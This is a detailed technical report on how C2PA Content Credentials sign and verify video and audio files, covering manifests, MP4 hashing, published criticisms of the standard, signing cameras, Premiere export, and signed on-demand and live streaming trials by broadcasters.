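# Content Credentials for Video and Audio

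## How a video or audio file is signed and checked

Content Credentials are digitally signed records that accompany a photo, video, sound recording or document. They state where the file came from and what people or software have since done to it. Anyone with a checking tool can read the record, see who signed it, and test whether the file still matches it.

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) promotes these records and publishes open-source tools for making and reading them. Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the CAI in November 2019, according to Dublin Core, a body that maintains metadata standards. A separate group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), develops the technical standard, which is also called C2PA. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic started the coalition in February 2021. According to C2PA's announcements, Sony joined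 its steering committee in 2022; Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined in 2024; and TikTok joined in July 2026. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates support the standard.

The work began with still images. The introductory example in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the text of version 2.3 of the standard, is still a photograph from a camera or phone, and the container that holds the records comes from the JPEG family of image standards. C2PA added video and audio formats over several versions. It was already revising its method for MP4 files in September 2022, and it added AVI video and AIFF audio in April 2023. C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 on 9 February, with support for live video, Ogg Vorbis audio and AVI files above two gigabytes. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026, and C2PA's *Use of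 Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper of 30 July, cites it as the reference text. The standard now covers AVI, WAV, AIFF, MP3, Ogg Vorbis, and MP4 and closely related formats.

### What a manifest contains

One signed record is called a manifest. Its smallest parts are assertions, which are single statements about the file, such as the device that recorded it, an edit, a thumbnail or a location. A claim lists the assertions with a hash of each. A hash is a short number computed from data so that any change to the data produces a different number. The signature covers the claim. Because the claim contains a hash of every assertion, and one assertion contains a hash of the file itself, the signature also protects the assertions and the file.

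The signer answers only for the assertions that C2PA calls "created", not for "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere in the workflow, such as a caption that a person typed in. The signer is usually a machine. In version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA took identified people out of the core standard and set up a default trust list for hardware and software certificates. A manifest on a news clip may therefore establish which model of camera produced the clip but not who was holding it.

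Most finished videos are made from earlier files, such as three clips and a music track, which are called ingredients. The new manifest contains an assertion for each ingredient, and the signing software should copy in any manifests the ingredients already had. Together, the manifests form the manifest store. The last one is the active manifest, and only its hash has to match the current file.

### Signing an MP4

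Suppose a camera or an editing program has just written an ordinary MP4. The signing software begins with the assertions. One of them must record whether the file is new ("created") or continues an earlier file ("opened"). The rest depend on what the software knows and what its user wants to disclose.

The software next creates the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to the file's exact bytes. A standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding. An MP4 consists of labelled boxes. The `mdat` box holds the compressed pictures and sound, while others hold the index a player needs and descriptive metadata. The software runs the file through a hash function (SHA-256 or one of its two longer versions), skipping the boxes on an exclusion list, and records both the hash and the list in the assertion. It must exclude at least the manifest, which will be stored inside the file, because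 a hash cannot cover a record that contains that same hash. Signers may exclude other parts as well, and much of the criticism of the standard concerns this freedom. Fragmented MP4, which splits video into many short segments, needs further hashes for the segments.

Inserting a manifest also shifts everything after it in the file, and the manifest's exact size is unknown until the signature exists. Where byte positions matter, C2PA prescribes two passes. The software first embeds a placeholder manifest with generous padding (C2PA recommends 25 kilobytes for the signature alone), which fixes the layout. It then fills in the real hash and signature.

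The software signs the claim with a private key, using conventional cryptography, and attaches an X.509 certificate, the kind also used to identify secure websites. In the certificate, a certificate authority vouches for the holder of the key. Two further steps are important but easy to skip. The software should ask a timestamp authority, an outside service, to countersign the signature with the current time. It should also fetch and store a statement from the certificate authority that the certificate has not been revoked.

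The last step is to embed the manifest store in the file. In an MP4, the store goes in its own box, which has the general-purpose type `uuid`. A WAV file is made up of chunks, and the store goes in a chunk labeled `C2PA`. In an MP3, it is an attached object in the ID3 tag, which also holds the title and the artist's name. Where embedding is impractical, the store can be kept in a separate `.c2pa` file or on a server.

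### Checking it

A checker looks for the manifest store inside the file. If it finds none, it tries any address that the file's metadata or the web server supplies, and then a neighbouring `.c2pa` file.

Once the checker has the store, it uses the public key in the certificate to test the signature on the claim, and compares each assertion with its hash in the claim. It also follows the chain of certificates from the signer to the issuing authorities, until it reaches an authority on a trust list or runs out of certificates. C2PA maintains the default list. Checking tools should let users add other lists, and may let them keep a private list of signers they know personally. The certificate must have been valid at the time given by the signature's trusted timestamp or, if there is no such timestamp, must be valid when the file is checked.

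The checker then recomputes the file's hash, with the same exclusions, and compares it with the recorded one. It cannot do this for ingredients, because the original clips are not normally available, but it can confirm that the ingredients' manifests are intact. The checker relies on the editing program to establish whether a clip matched its manifest at import. The program must run the full check at that point and record the result in the new manifest.

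C2PA defines three grades for the result. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid one also has an intact signature from a certificate that was in date and that the checker does not know to be revoked. A trusted one is valid and comes from a signer whose certificate leads to a trust list. The standard gives each outcome a code, and for an MP4 the cases that matter most look like this:

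| Case | What the checker reports |
|---|---|
| One byte of the video differs | Failure: `assertion.bmffHash.mismatch` |
| One byte differs inside an excluded box | No failure; a notice, `assertion.bmffHash.additionalExclusionsPresent`, if the signer excluded more than the manifest |
| The signer's certificate leads to no trust list | Failure: `signingCredential.untrusted` |
| The file has no manifest | No validation result |
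| The file points to an online manifest that the checker cannot fetch | Failure: `manifest.inaccessible` |

A single flipped bit, a complete re-encoding that looks identical to a viewer, and a manifest that belongs to another file all produce the mismatch code. The code does not show which of these happened or where in the video the difference lies. C2PA advises tools not to display the provenance data of such a file at all. A tool that does display it must warn that the data is not valid and that nobody should attribute it to the signer.

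Two passages of the standard are hard to reconcile when the signer is unknown. The definitions allow a manifest to be valid without being trusted, which suggests a mild result such as "intact, but from someone we don't know". But the checking procedure has the checker reject the claim as soon as the chain of certificates fails. Programmers working in good faith could easily build tools that word this case differently.

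A missing manifest is not evidence of anything, because using the standard is voluntary, most existing recordings predate it, and ordinary handling can strip a manifest out. A soft binding, such as a watermark, is one way to recover a stripped manifest. If an editor imports an unsigned clip, the new manifest can record the clip's provenance as unknown.

### What a valid credential does not show

According to C2PA (2025), credentials show whether provenance data is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true. A signing camera will sign a staged scene or footage of a television screen. If a signer states something false, the signature proves only that the signer stated it. The history may also be incomplete, because someone can edit a clip in a program that ignores credentials, and a later program can then sign the result. C2PA holds that people can still trust such a file if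 they trust whoever signed it last. That seems reasonable when the last signer is a broadcaster with a reputation to lose, but less so when it is an app that signs whatever its users give it.

A location in the file's ordinary metadata becomes the signer's statement only if the signing software copies it into a created assertion. This is true even when the hash covers the metadata. Few viewers who see a map pin next to a video will know whether the signer stated that location.

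### The April 2026 criticism

These limits are by design. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media: Why the C2PA Specifications Fall Short* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard also fails at the narrower job it was designed to do. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. In a longer technical study, Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the standard, several checking tools and an early version of C2PA's certification scheme, and modelled the core protocols formally. The four worked examples in the shorter paper are all still images, and how far each objection applies to video and audio depends on which part of the system it concerns.

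The best-known objection to the standard is that it does not protect bytes inside the exclusion ranges. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts a photograph's GPS position in an excluded range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in one such photograph, and ProofMode Verify, a C2PA-certified checker, missed the change and displayed the false location. They accept that exclusions serve privacy by letting someone remove a location later, but propose additional signatures for that purpose.

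MP4 has the same weakness, because its hard binding uses an exclusion list and a signer can add a metadata box to that list. C2PA tells signing software to include metadata in the hash where possible, and to ensure that changes to excluded data cannot alter how anyone interprets the file. The Pixel's GPS field is hard to reconcile with the second rule. For video and audio, the practical danger is a false place, date or title on a genuine recording. Changing the pictures or sound would still cause a hash mismatch, unless the signer had excluded those too.

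The other technical objections are about the signature, the certificate and the checking tools. These work in much the same way for every format, so the objections apply fully to video and audio.

Revocation is probably the most serious weakness. When a signing key leaks or someone misuses it, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if checkers look for the revocation. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues blame the standard for making this check optional. Version 2.3 is slightly stricter, since it says a checker "shall attempt" to find out the certificate's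 status, but it also includes a code for checkers that chose to skip the online query, so their complaint is still largely correct. A forged video signed with a compromised key would pass in the same way.

The timestamp is not part of the data that the signer signs, so someone can remove it and attach another. Golaszewski and colleagues found that checkers display the new date without indicating that it may not be the original. An honest timestamp authority stamps only the current time, so a swap should only make a recording look newer than it is. That is still a problem for a journalist who needs to prove that a clip existed before a certain event.

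Credentials can also expire. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. Under C2PA's rules, a manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when its signing certificate expires. Adding a timestamp at signing prevents this, but C2PA only recommends timestamps, so a broadcaster building an archive has to insist on them.

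Contradictory results like those in the Nikon case might matter less if certification excluded bad tools. C2PA launched a conformance programme in late 2025, which it says is meant to ensure that products showing the Content Credentials badge handle the data accurately. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification rests largely on companies' reports about themselves, that nobody examines a product's behaviour or source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for checkers. These criticisms apply to video and audio as well as photographs.

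C2PA does not appear to have responded publicly to the paper, judging by its announcements up to the end of July 2026. Those that followed the paper concern TikTok's promotion and guidance on labelling AI content. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro had already incorporated some of their suggestions before the paper came out. One likely example is a new field where signing software can state which version of the standard it followed, since the missing version number was among their explanations for contradictory results. The field is optional, and checkers may ignore it. They say version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns.

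## Recording and editing with credentials

A news clip can have a complete history only if the camera that records it also signs it. Cameras that sign photos were already on sale when Sony announced the PXW-Z300, a camcorder for news crews, in July 2025. It was the first camcorder to sign video, according to PetaPixel's *Sony’s PXW-Z300 Camcorder Is World’s First to Support Content Authenticity* (2025).

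### Signing in the camera

The PXW-Z300 adds the credential as it records. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verified Video*, Elliot Marris of Sony told an audience that the camera binds the credential to the footage itself, so there is no separate file to lose or modify.

The main restriction is the file format. The camera signs only MP4 files, and only with a separate licence that Sony offers in some regions, according to GTC's copy of the launch release, *Sony launches the PXW-Z300 new XDCAM camcorder supporting digital signature technology*. Its main recording formats use MXF (Material Exchange Format), a wrapper common in professional broadcasting. The release mentions MP4 as the format for proxies, the lighter copies that let a newsroom start editing quickly. If the camera makes no other MP4 files, it can sign only the proxy, not the full-quality master.

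Sony added video signing to the PXW-Z300 after the camera's release. ProVideo Coalition reported that Sony opened its verification site to video on 30 October 2025 and began selling one-year licences for signing video. The five supported models were the PXW-Z300, Alpha 1 II, Alpha 9 III, FX3 and FX30.

The camera needs a certificate as well as a licence. Sony provides a default certificate for free but does not guarantee that signatures made with it will be valid. To be sure of valid signatures, the buyer needs a certificate that links to a trust list. A newsroom that doesn't know this could record for weeks before finding that checkers report every clip as coming from an unknown signer.

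Sony's *Digital Signature Function* (2024), the manual for signing on the Alpha and FX cameras, lists other kinds of video that the cameras do not sign, including slow-motion, quick-motion and time-lapse recordings, 8K video, MP4 files above 222 megabits per second, and video sent to an external device. The cameras also write no signature if the operator has enabled recording during streaming. The screen shows one icon for Sony's own signature and another for Content Credentials. If only Sony's icon appears, the file will not have a C2PA signature. The PXW-Z300 is a different type of camera and may have different limits. Crews using any of these models would benefit from making a test recording first.

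The manual also describes a privacy risk. When signing is on, the operator cannot stop the camera from writing its serial number. The number helps a picture desk identify which of its cameras recorded a clip, but it could expose a contributor who needs to stay anonymous.

Some Sony cameras capture depth data along with the picture, which can show that the subject was three-dimensional and so help detect footage filmed from a television screen. The depth data is Sony's own addition to C2PA, and professional organisations check it on Sony's site. The PXW-Z300, a camcorder Sony designed for news, does not support it.

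Sony offers less to freelancers than to newsrooms. Its *Camera Authenticity Solution* for news organisations accepts signed video, within limits on format and bitrate. Individual photographers can use Camera Verify to issue an online report that a camera took a given picture, and share the link with clients. In December 2026 Sony still restricted the service to JPEG and raw photographs, with the note "Video is not supported". The $24.99-a-year signing licence on the same page has the same restriction.

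### Premiere and Media Encoder

Editing programs have to preserve the history of the footage they receive. Adobe's Premiere is a widely used video editor, and Media Encoder is its companion program for exporting and converting files. Adobe first added Content Credentials to both for the narrower purpose of disclosing the use of its own generative AI tools, such as Firefly. In the July 2024 beta, which Adobe's *Now in Beta* (2024) announced, if a sequence contained material from those tools, the program notified the user that the export would include credentials.

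*Now in Beta* (Crossman, 2025) describes a second beta, in November 2025, that added verified names, links to social accounts, requests that AI companies not train on the work, and scanning of imported files. According to Adobe's *Take Control of Your Video Attribution with Content Credentials at Export* (2026), Media Encoder 26.2 offered the identity and training options in its own export settings in April 2026.

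In the current version of Premiere, an editor can have credentials validated automatically on every imported file, or right-click a clip to scan it by hand. A column in the project panel shows the result. Switching on the automatic check makes sense because nobody can repeat it later from the finished report alone.

Premiere keeps any credentials in the source files during editing and packages them into the export, where the clips become ingredients. Francis Crossman, who manages Premiere at Adobe, demonstrated this at the CAI event with a clip that Marris had shot on a PXW-Z300. The German broadcaster WDR then played the exported video in its own player.

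At export, the editor can add a verified name. In the November 2025 beta, Adobe verified names through LinkedIn. *C2PA and Media Provenance updates* (Quinn, 2025) explains that the rules for such names now come from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. The do-not-train setting is a request, and Crossman acknowledged that not all AI systems would comply. Adobe's staff have not always described the setting clearly. When a user praised the opt-out in Media Encoder 26.2, an Adobe community manager replied, "This is not about training," although the announcement above the comment explained that option.

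Adobe's help page, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists eight formats that Premiere can export with Content Credentials: MP4, QuickTime MOV, AVI, WAV, MP3, JPEG, PNG and TIFF. These are the same eight as in July 2024. The list includes WAV and MP3, so a radio report or podcast exported from Premiere can also carry a credential. It does not include AIFF or Ogg Vorbis, which C2PA supports.

Users have raised several problems on Adobe's forum, and the help page settles only some of them:

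- **MXF.** A user asked in March 2026 whether MXF support was coming. Six months later the format was still missing from the list. This is only partly Adobe's doing, since MXF is not among the video formats that C2PA covers either.
- **Reliance on an online service.** Another user objected to sending media and metadata to Adobe's sites. An Adobe community manager answered that Premiere embeds the metadata locally. That deals with the worry about uploading footage, but editors still set their name, accounts and training preference on a web page. Media Encoder stores a copy of those settings when it starts, and anyone who changes them must press Refresh or the next export will use the old ones.
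- **Viewing credentials inside the program.** In November 2025 Premiere could show very little of a credential, so users had to upload the file to Adobe's Inspect tool to read it properly. Premiere now displays a status for each clip and details for the selected sequence in the export window.
- **Too few social networks.** The user who objected to the online service also complained that the available networks were of little use in his country. Adobe's help page mentions linked accounts without naming the networks, so it is unclear whether the choice has grown.

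### A 90-second report

Suppose an editor uses Premiere to make a 90-second report on a street protest. Fifty seconds come from a 12-minute MP4 that a colleague recorded on a PXW-Z300 with a certificate from a trusted authority. Another 25 seconds come from an agency clip with no credentials. The last 15 seconds show captions over a background the editor made with Firefly. The editor validates all the files on import, adds a verified name and exports an MP4.

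| Part | What the final manifest can record | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed camera clip | The camera's own manifest, and whether the clip matched it at import | Whether someone staged the scene, and what happened in the eleven minutes that the editor left out |
| Unsigned agency clip | That the editor used a clip of unknown provenance | Who filmed it, when and where, and whether it is real footage at all |
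| AI-generated background | The generator's manifest, with its statement that AI made the picture | Whether the editor had a good reason to use it |
| Whole report | The editor's name, the do-not-train request and a hash of the finished file | Whether the narration is accurate |

The main weakness is the agency clip, whose provenance the manifest lists as unknown. The editor could type the agency's name into a caption field, but the signer would not vouch for a "gathered" statement like that. If the editor had made the background with a tool that adds no credentials, the manifest would also list its provenance as unknown, so it cannot distinguish an unsigned genuine clip from an unsigned synthetic one. A voice-over from an ordinary sound recorder would have the same problem.

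Viewers have to trust Premiere even for the signed clip, because they cannot compare these 50 seconds with the 12-minute original. If the editor had worked from the camera's MXF master, there would have been no camera manifest to carry over, and two of the three parts would have been of unknown provenance, even though a signing camera had filmed one of them.

The AI entry could also mislead people. A tool that summarizes the whole history as "contains AI-generated material" would be correct about this report, but some viewers would conclude that the protest was fake.

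### Demonstrations and daily use

The BBC's research department, BBC R&D, tested the PXW-Z300 before it went on sale, as part of an industry project called Stamping Your Content. *The new camera that verifies video at the point of capture* (Parnall and Halford, 2025) describes the work. BBC R&D and the British news producer ITN set the project's challenge, and the other news organisations that joined included the Associated Press and the Irish and Finnish public broadcasters.

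The team filmed the BBC correspondent Marc Cieslak with a pre-release camera, then used Runway's Aleph model to put AI-generated backgrounds behind him. The credentials let a viewer see that a real camera had recorded the original and that someone had altered it. The wider project built an open-source tool that signs finished files with a publisher's own certificate, and a plug-in that checks the signed files. It also tested watermarks and fingerprints as ways to restore credentials that processing had removed.

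The BBC and Sony's camera test produced what Sony calls a demonstration video. Parnall and Halford give no figures for how many files went through the system or how often a credential was lost. TVBEurope's *Power to the people* reports that the project added credentials at capture and again at publication, whatever happened in the newsroom in between. This is a sensible shortcut, because the publisher's signature protects the finished file even if the editing system has lost the camera's record. In that case, however, the viewer has to trust the publisher about the footage, without a chain of records back to the camera.

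A few months earlier, Charlie Halford of BBC R&D had told Pennington (2025) that the middle part was difficult because few makers of editing tools had adopted C2PA and the BBC's production chain included custom software that only the BBC could change. He also pointed out that footage from the field may contain exact GPS coordinates, and that publishing them could endanger a camera crew or a member of the public in a war zone. Better software will not solve this problem by itself, because somebody has to decide, case by case, what to remove.

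Brendan Quinn, who runs the news industry's technical standards body, the IPTC, reported in 2025 that the French public broadcaster France Télévisions was signing daily news content. Under the IPTC's approach, publishers sign what they produce, which suits daily work because a newsroom can start without replacing its cameras. The signature lets the audience confirm that a clip came from the broadcaster, which is valuable when forgers copy a channel's logo and graphics, but it does not by itself document how the broadcaster got the footage.

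Signing under a publisher's name also has a practical weakness. The IPTC keeps its own list of verified news publishers, but Quinn notes that each maker of a checking tool decides whether to support lists beyond C2PA's. One tool could therefore show a signed clip as coming from a recognised broadcaster, while another shows the signer as unknown.

In September 2026, Sony and Reuters addressed the gap in credentials between recording and publication. Sony (2026) describes a near-live system that lets editors start work while the recording is still arriving. The camera signs the video, and the system transfers it in pieces to a Time-Addressable Media Store, which is shared and holds media in short segments. Version 8.2 of the store's specification defines how to handle fragmented MP4 segments without losing their C2PA data. Reuters then retrieves the segments with their credentials and edits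 and packages them in compatible software such as Media Backbone Hive. A watermark serves as a backup.

This is the most complete chain of the three, and as described it solves the problem that the BBC project worked around. The companies showed it on their stands at the IBC trade fair in Amsterdam from 11 to 14 September, but the announcement does not establish that Reuters uses it for its everyday output. The "world-first" label comes from Sony's own research, and the announcement contains no measurements of delay, lost credentials or watermark recovery.

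### What newsrooms still need

Most newsrooms could not copy the Reuters set-up with the equipment they have. After a broadcasters' summit in Tokyo in October 2026, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine") (Kodera, 2026) reported that Premiere supported C2PA but specialist news editing tools did not. Broadcasters would also need support in their asset managers, video servers and encoders. The system has begun to work in practice for photographs, and more of those reaching broadcasters now have credentials.

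Kodera recommends that broadcasters sign at capture, use an identity for the organisation, audit what their content management systems keep, require C2PA support when buying equipment, and measure how many credentials survive the workflow. The last may be the most useful, since the BBC, Sony and Reuters accounts don't include that figure. A newsroom could start measuring this with a few dozen signed clips and a list of the systems they pass through.

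Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has an unusually strong reason to prove that its material is genuine, because manipulated images are part of the disinformation around the war. Even so, it launched its Content Credentials system as a beta for photos only, with audio and video to follow. Readers of its website can open a "cr" mark beside a picture to see its origin and edits. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that sign photos and for services to transfer and process the pictures. The certificate company SSL.com supplied free certificates, including one that identifies Suspilne as the publisher.

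The BBC's beta covers images, and the team wants to be sure users understand the data before extending it, according to the BBC's statement of 20 July 2026 in CEETV's *BBC: Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026). The statement is a little confusing because it earlier mentions that users can see the origin of "images and videos". Starting with stills looks sound given the state of video tools, but it means this wartime project has yet to provide any evidence about video or audio.

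SMPTE, the standards body for film and television engineering, surveyed 127 professionals, including broadcasters, manufacturers, post-production specialists and archivists, for a report published in November 2026. *SMPTE Publishes Engineering Report on Content Authenticity* (Priestley, 2026) summarises the report, which lists many of the remaining gaps. According to the report, people need to be able to maintain and amend provenance through editing, conversion, distribution and long-term archiving, and to transfer it between formats without loss. They also need common terminology and a way to remove identifying details to protect contributors and confidential sources.

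The report proposes supporting provenance information in MXF without changing the core standard. That matters for cost, because broadcasters have built cameras, servers and archives around the format and will not replace them all just to add signatures. If it works, a crew could sign the full-quality master as well as the MP4. For now these are requirements from a survey, which SMPTE presents as a basis for further collaboration and "potential standards development".

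## Re-encoded, streamed and live video

Viewers rarely receive the same file that a newsroom exports, because streaming services compress it again at several quality levels to suit different devices and connection speeds. Re-encoding replaces the bytes that the hard binding covers, so the original manifest cannot match any of the new versions.

Remuxing an MP4 breaks its binding even though the compressed pictures and sound are unchanged. This is because the hash defined by C2PA (2026) includes the position of each top-level box in the file. Before putting a video on the web, many programs move its index from the end of the file to the start so that playback can begin sooner, and this change alone makes the file fail validation.

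### Signing again after re-encoding

A service that re-encodes a file can solve this problem by signing the result. It first checks the source against its manifest, as an editing program does when importing a clip. It then makes the new versions, computes a new hard binding for each, records the source as an ingredient and signs. Viewers have to trust that the service's new versions show the same pictures as the source.

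The number of segments to hash grows with the number of versions of a video. In *Design and Implementation of Content Provenance using C2PA Signatures in Live Streaming*, a master's thesis at TU Berlin, Nys (2025) explains that the two main streaming systems, HLS and DASH, offer each video in several versions, such as different quality levels and languages, and split each version into short segments. The player switches between versions as the connection changes. If a service offers a ten-minute report at six video quality levels and with two audio tracks, all in four-second segments, it has 1,200 segments to hash.

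A streaming service can probably cover several quality levels of a video with a single signed manifest, because one hash assertion can hold separate sets of hashes for several files. An example in the standard has three. The operational demands are harder to meet, since the encoding system needs a certificate and a well-protected key, and has to read credentials from its input as well as write them to its output. If the service adds another quality level later, it has to sign again.

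In March 2025 Pennington reported that Amazon was working to add Content Credentials to AWS Elemental MediaConvert, which converts files for broadcast and streaming at scale. This would suit broadcasters, because the program that makes the new versions would also sign them.

### Checking one segment of a video on demand

Most streaming services use fragmented MP4. If the manifest contained one hash for a whole film, the player would have to download the whole film before it could check the first scene. For video on demand, C2PA solves this with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one.

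The signing software hashes every segment. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, called the root. The signed manifest contains the root. Each segment comes with the few other hashes that a player needs to compute the root from that segment.

A ten-minute video in four-second segments has 150 segments. The rows of its tree contain 150, 75, 38, 19, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 hashes. If a viewer jumps to 6 minutes 40 seconds, where segment 101 begins, the player downloads and hashes that segment. It then joins the result with the hash of the neighbouring segment, hashes the pair, and repeats this up the tree, for eight steps in total. If the final hash matches the signed root, the segment is unchanged and in its proper place. The check requires eight sibling hashes of 32 bytes each, or 256 bytes, and none of the other 149 segments.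 Some segments near the end need fewer hashes because the last places in the tree are empty.

The signer may store a lower row of the tree in place of the root. If the manifest holds all 150 segment hashes, they take 4,800 bytes and the segments need no extra hashes. If it holds the row of five, those hashes take 160 bytes and each segment carries up to another 160. The full list is small enough for a short clip. For a long film, a higher row makes more sense because every viewer has to download the manifest before playback starts.

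The manifest also contains a hash of the initialization segment. An ordinary MP4 can use a tree too, if the signer divides its picture and sound data into blocks.

### Two methods for live video

A signer can build the tree only when it has the whole video. *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026), by Irdeto, which sells video security technology, gives the example of a live interview, where nobody knows what the guest will say next. The signer could rebuild the tree as the programme goes on, but each new segment would change the root, so players would need a newly signed manifest every few seconds.

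When Nys finished his thesis in July 2025, the standard had no rules for live streams. He adapted the existing method for fragmented MP4 to a live test system and proposed an alternative designed for live use. Version 2.3 of the standard specifies two methods, and in both the signer signs each segment as it comes out of the encoder.

The simpler method puts a full manifest in every segment. Each manifest has its own signature and identifies the previous segment's manifest, so the segments form a chain. According to *Manifest Box Validation*, the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's documentation for its open-source checking library, a player can check such a stream without keys from the initialization segment. If somebody removes or reorders segments, the next manifest identifies a predecessor that the player hasn't received, and the library reports a broken chain. When a viewer joins midway,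 the player has no earlier manifest to compare, so the library skips that test for the first segment.

The second method, Verifiable Segment Info, puts the full manifest only in the initialization segment. That manifest lists one or more session keys, and the main signature authenticates them. Each later segment carries a short message containing the segment's number, its hash and a signature made with a session key. Because the encoder signs with these short-lived keys, the main private key can be kept somewhere safer. The broadcaster can also use different keys for different tracks.

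Irdeto says that both methods work with existing codecs and playlists, and that older players ignore the extra data. If this is true across the equipment in use, a broadcaster can start signing before most of its audience has a player that checks signatures.

The choice of method also affects what happens when another company re-encodes a live stream. Norsk's *C2paSigningSettings interface* describes a live-video toolkit that can check an incoming signed stream, process it, and sign the output with each incoming segment recorded as an ingredient. It can record ingredients only with a full manifest in every segment, since the short messages have no room for them. If an incoming segment has no verified manifest, the software signs the output without recording that segment as an ingredient and notifies the operator. So, at least in this product, a chain of companies that wants to preserve the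 history segment by segment has to use the heavier method.

### What the player checks

The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation* sets out how the same library handles Verifiable Segment Info. It first checks the manifest in the initialization segment and extracts the session keys, keeping only those that are properly bound to the signer and have not expired. It then makes four checks on each segment:

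1. It looks for a session key with the ID that the segment's message gives, and confirms that the key is still in date.
2. It uses that key to test the signature on the message.
3. It hashes the segment and compares the result with the signed hash.
4. It compares the segment's number with the numbers it has already seen.

The results below follow that page and the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Results and Error Codes*. Other players may word them differently. The last column lists harmless events that could look the same.

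| What arrives | What the library reports | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 44 straight after segment 40 | A gap, with 41 to 43 listed as missing; segment 44 counts as invalid | A failed download, or a viewer skipping ahead |
| Segment 40 a second time | A duplicate; the segment counts as invalid | The player fetched it twice |
| A segment whose session key has expired | `livevideo.sessionkey.invalid` | The player missed a new initialization segment |
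| A segment with altered pictures | `livevideo.segment.invalid` | Somebody re-encoded the stream without signing it again |
| A segment with no C2PA message | Neither a pass nor a failure | An advertisement |

A gap in the segment numbers makes the next segment invalid even if its signature and hash are valid. That is reasonable when somebody has cut a sentence from a speech, but if a player treated every skip by the viewer as a gap, people would soon learn to ignore the warning. A careful programmer can avoid this because the library keeps its record of past numbers separately and lets the player start a new one. The record holds the last 32 numbers, or about two minutes of four-second segments. The library would still catch a repeat of an older segment, because its number would be lower than the last one.

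Unsigned segments are harder to handle. The library returns an empty result, and the sample code skips to the next segment. If an attacker replaces segment 41 with an unsigned fake, the player detects the gap only when segment 42 arrives, and the viewer may already have seen the fake. If the attacker inserts the fake between segments 41 and 42, the numbers stay in order and no failure appears. The library cannot distinguish this from an advertisement. A player therefore has to remove its credential mark as soon as an unsigned segment starts, even if nothing has failed.

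*Draft 3 of HSTP-MMAuth* (Sodagar, 2026), a draft technical paper for the International Telecommunication Union, proposes that inserted advertisements should not affect verification of the main programme and may carry their own credentials. It also recommends that a player show "not yet verified" when data for a check arrives late. This avoids false alarms for viewers with poor connections.

The lifetime of a session key is a compromise between preventing replays and allowing later viewing. Session keys in Norsk last 24 hours by default. Somebody could record a signed stream in the morning and send it out in the afternoon as if it were live, and a new viewer's player would find valid keys and consecutive numbers. Shorter lifetimes limit such replays. But the library compares a key's expiry with the current time, so every segment fails the check for a viewer who watches the recording a day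 later. A broadcaster that offers live programmes for catch-up viewing should sign the finished recording again, and can then use a Merkle tree.

### How much data the signatures add

At the Mile-High Video conference in February 2026, Roberto Ramos-Chávez of the software company Unified Streaming presented a test system for signing live video. With session keys, signing added 0.56% to the bandwidth. Earlier work had reported about 5% when every segment carried a full manifest, on streams below 1.5 Mbit/s. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports both figures, but not the segment length or bitrate behind the 0.56%. The two percentages come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

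A four-second segment at 1 Mbit/s contains 500,000 bytes, so an overhead of 5% adds 25,000 bytes and an overhead of 0.56% adds about 2,800. Even 2,800 bytes looks too high for one short message, since a signature of the type Norsk uses takes 64 bytes and a SHA-256 hash takes 32. Unified Streaming may have tested smaller segments, or also counted the manifest in the initialization segment.

A manifest is about the same size whatever the picture quality, so the percentage it adds depends heavily on the stream. Those 25,000 bytes would add only 0.6% to a four-second segment at 8 Mbit/s, but 39% to the 64,000-byte segment of a radio stream at 128 kbit/s. Shorter segments, which broadcasters use to reduce delay, increase the percentage. A full manifest per segment is practical for high-definition video on good connections, but hard to justify for audio or for phones on weak networks. A player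 picks the quality level that fits the connection, so a large overhead could give some viewers a poorer picture.

### CBC/Radio-Canada and WDR

Two public broadcasters have tried signed streaming with technology companies. In 2025 CBC/Radio-Canada worked with AWS, Amazon's cloud division, whose earlier tool for Content Credentials could not handle the fragmented MP4 files the broadcaster uses. In the new system, a user converts a video into segments with MediaConvert or the free program ffmpeg, uploads them with a file of descriptive metadata, and has the system sign them. A DASH player then checks each segment during playback. The player shows a "Cr" icon in the corner, and clicking it opens a panel with the metadata and the result of the checks.

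The project handles finished videos rather than live ones. It converts and signs them in separate steps, so the signer has to be sure nobody has altered the files in between. *Ensuring Video Authenticity with C2PA on AWS* (Chandra, O'Connor and Hess, 2025) describes "minimal buffering", but AWS's own account contains no timings and lists delay among the questions a broadcaster should investigate. AWS states that the system is a prototype and "not intended for production use".

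WDR showed the Premiere-edited Sony clip in a player that, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, is open source and plays HLS streams.

At the NAB trade show in April 2026, WDR, Unified Streaming and the software firm Qualabs demonstrated signed live and on-demand streams. WDR supplied programmes labelled with its name, the station and the title. Unified Streaming's server signed each segment as it packaged it, and Qualabs' open-source checker tested the signatures inside the player. Unified Streaming's *Verifiable Authenticity for Streaming Video* (2026) reports that the two companies' products, built separately, worked together under version 2.4 of the standard. This is useful evidence that one company's player can check another company's streams.

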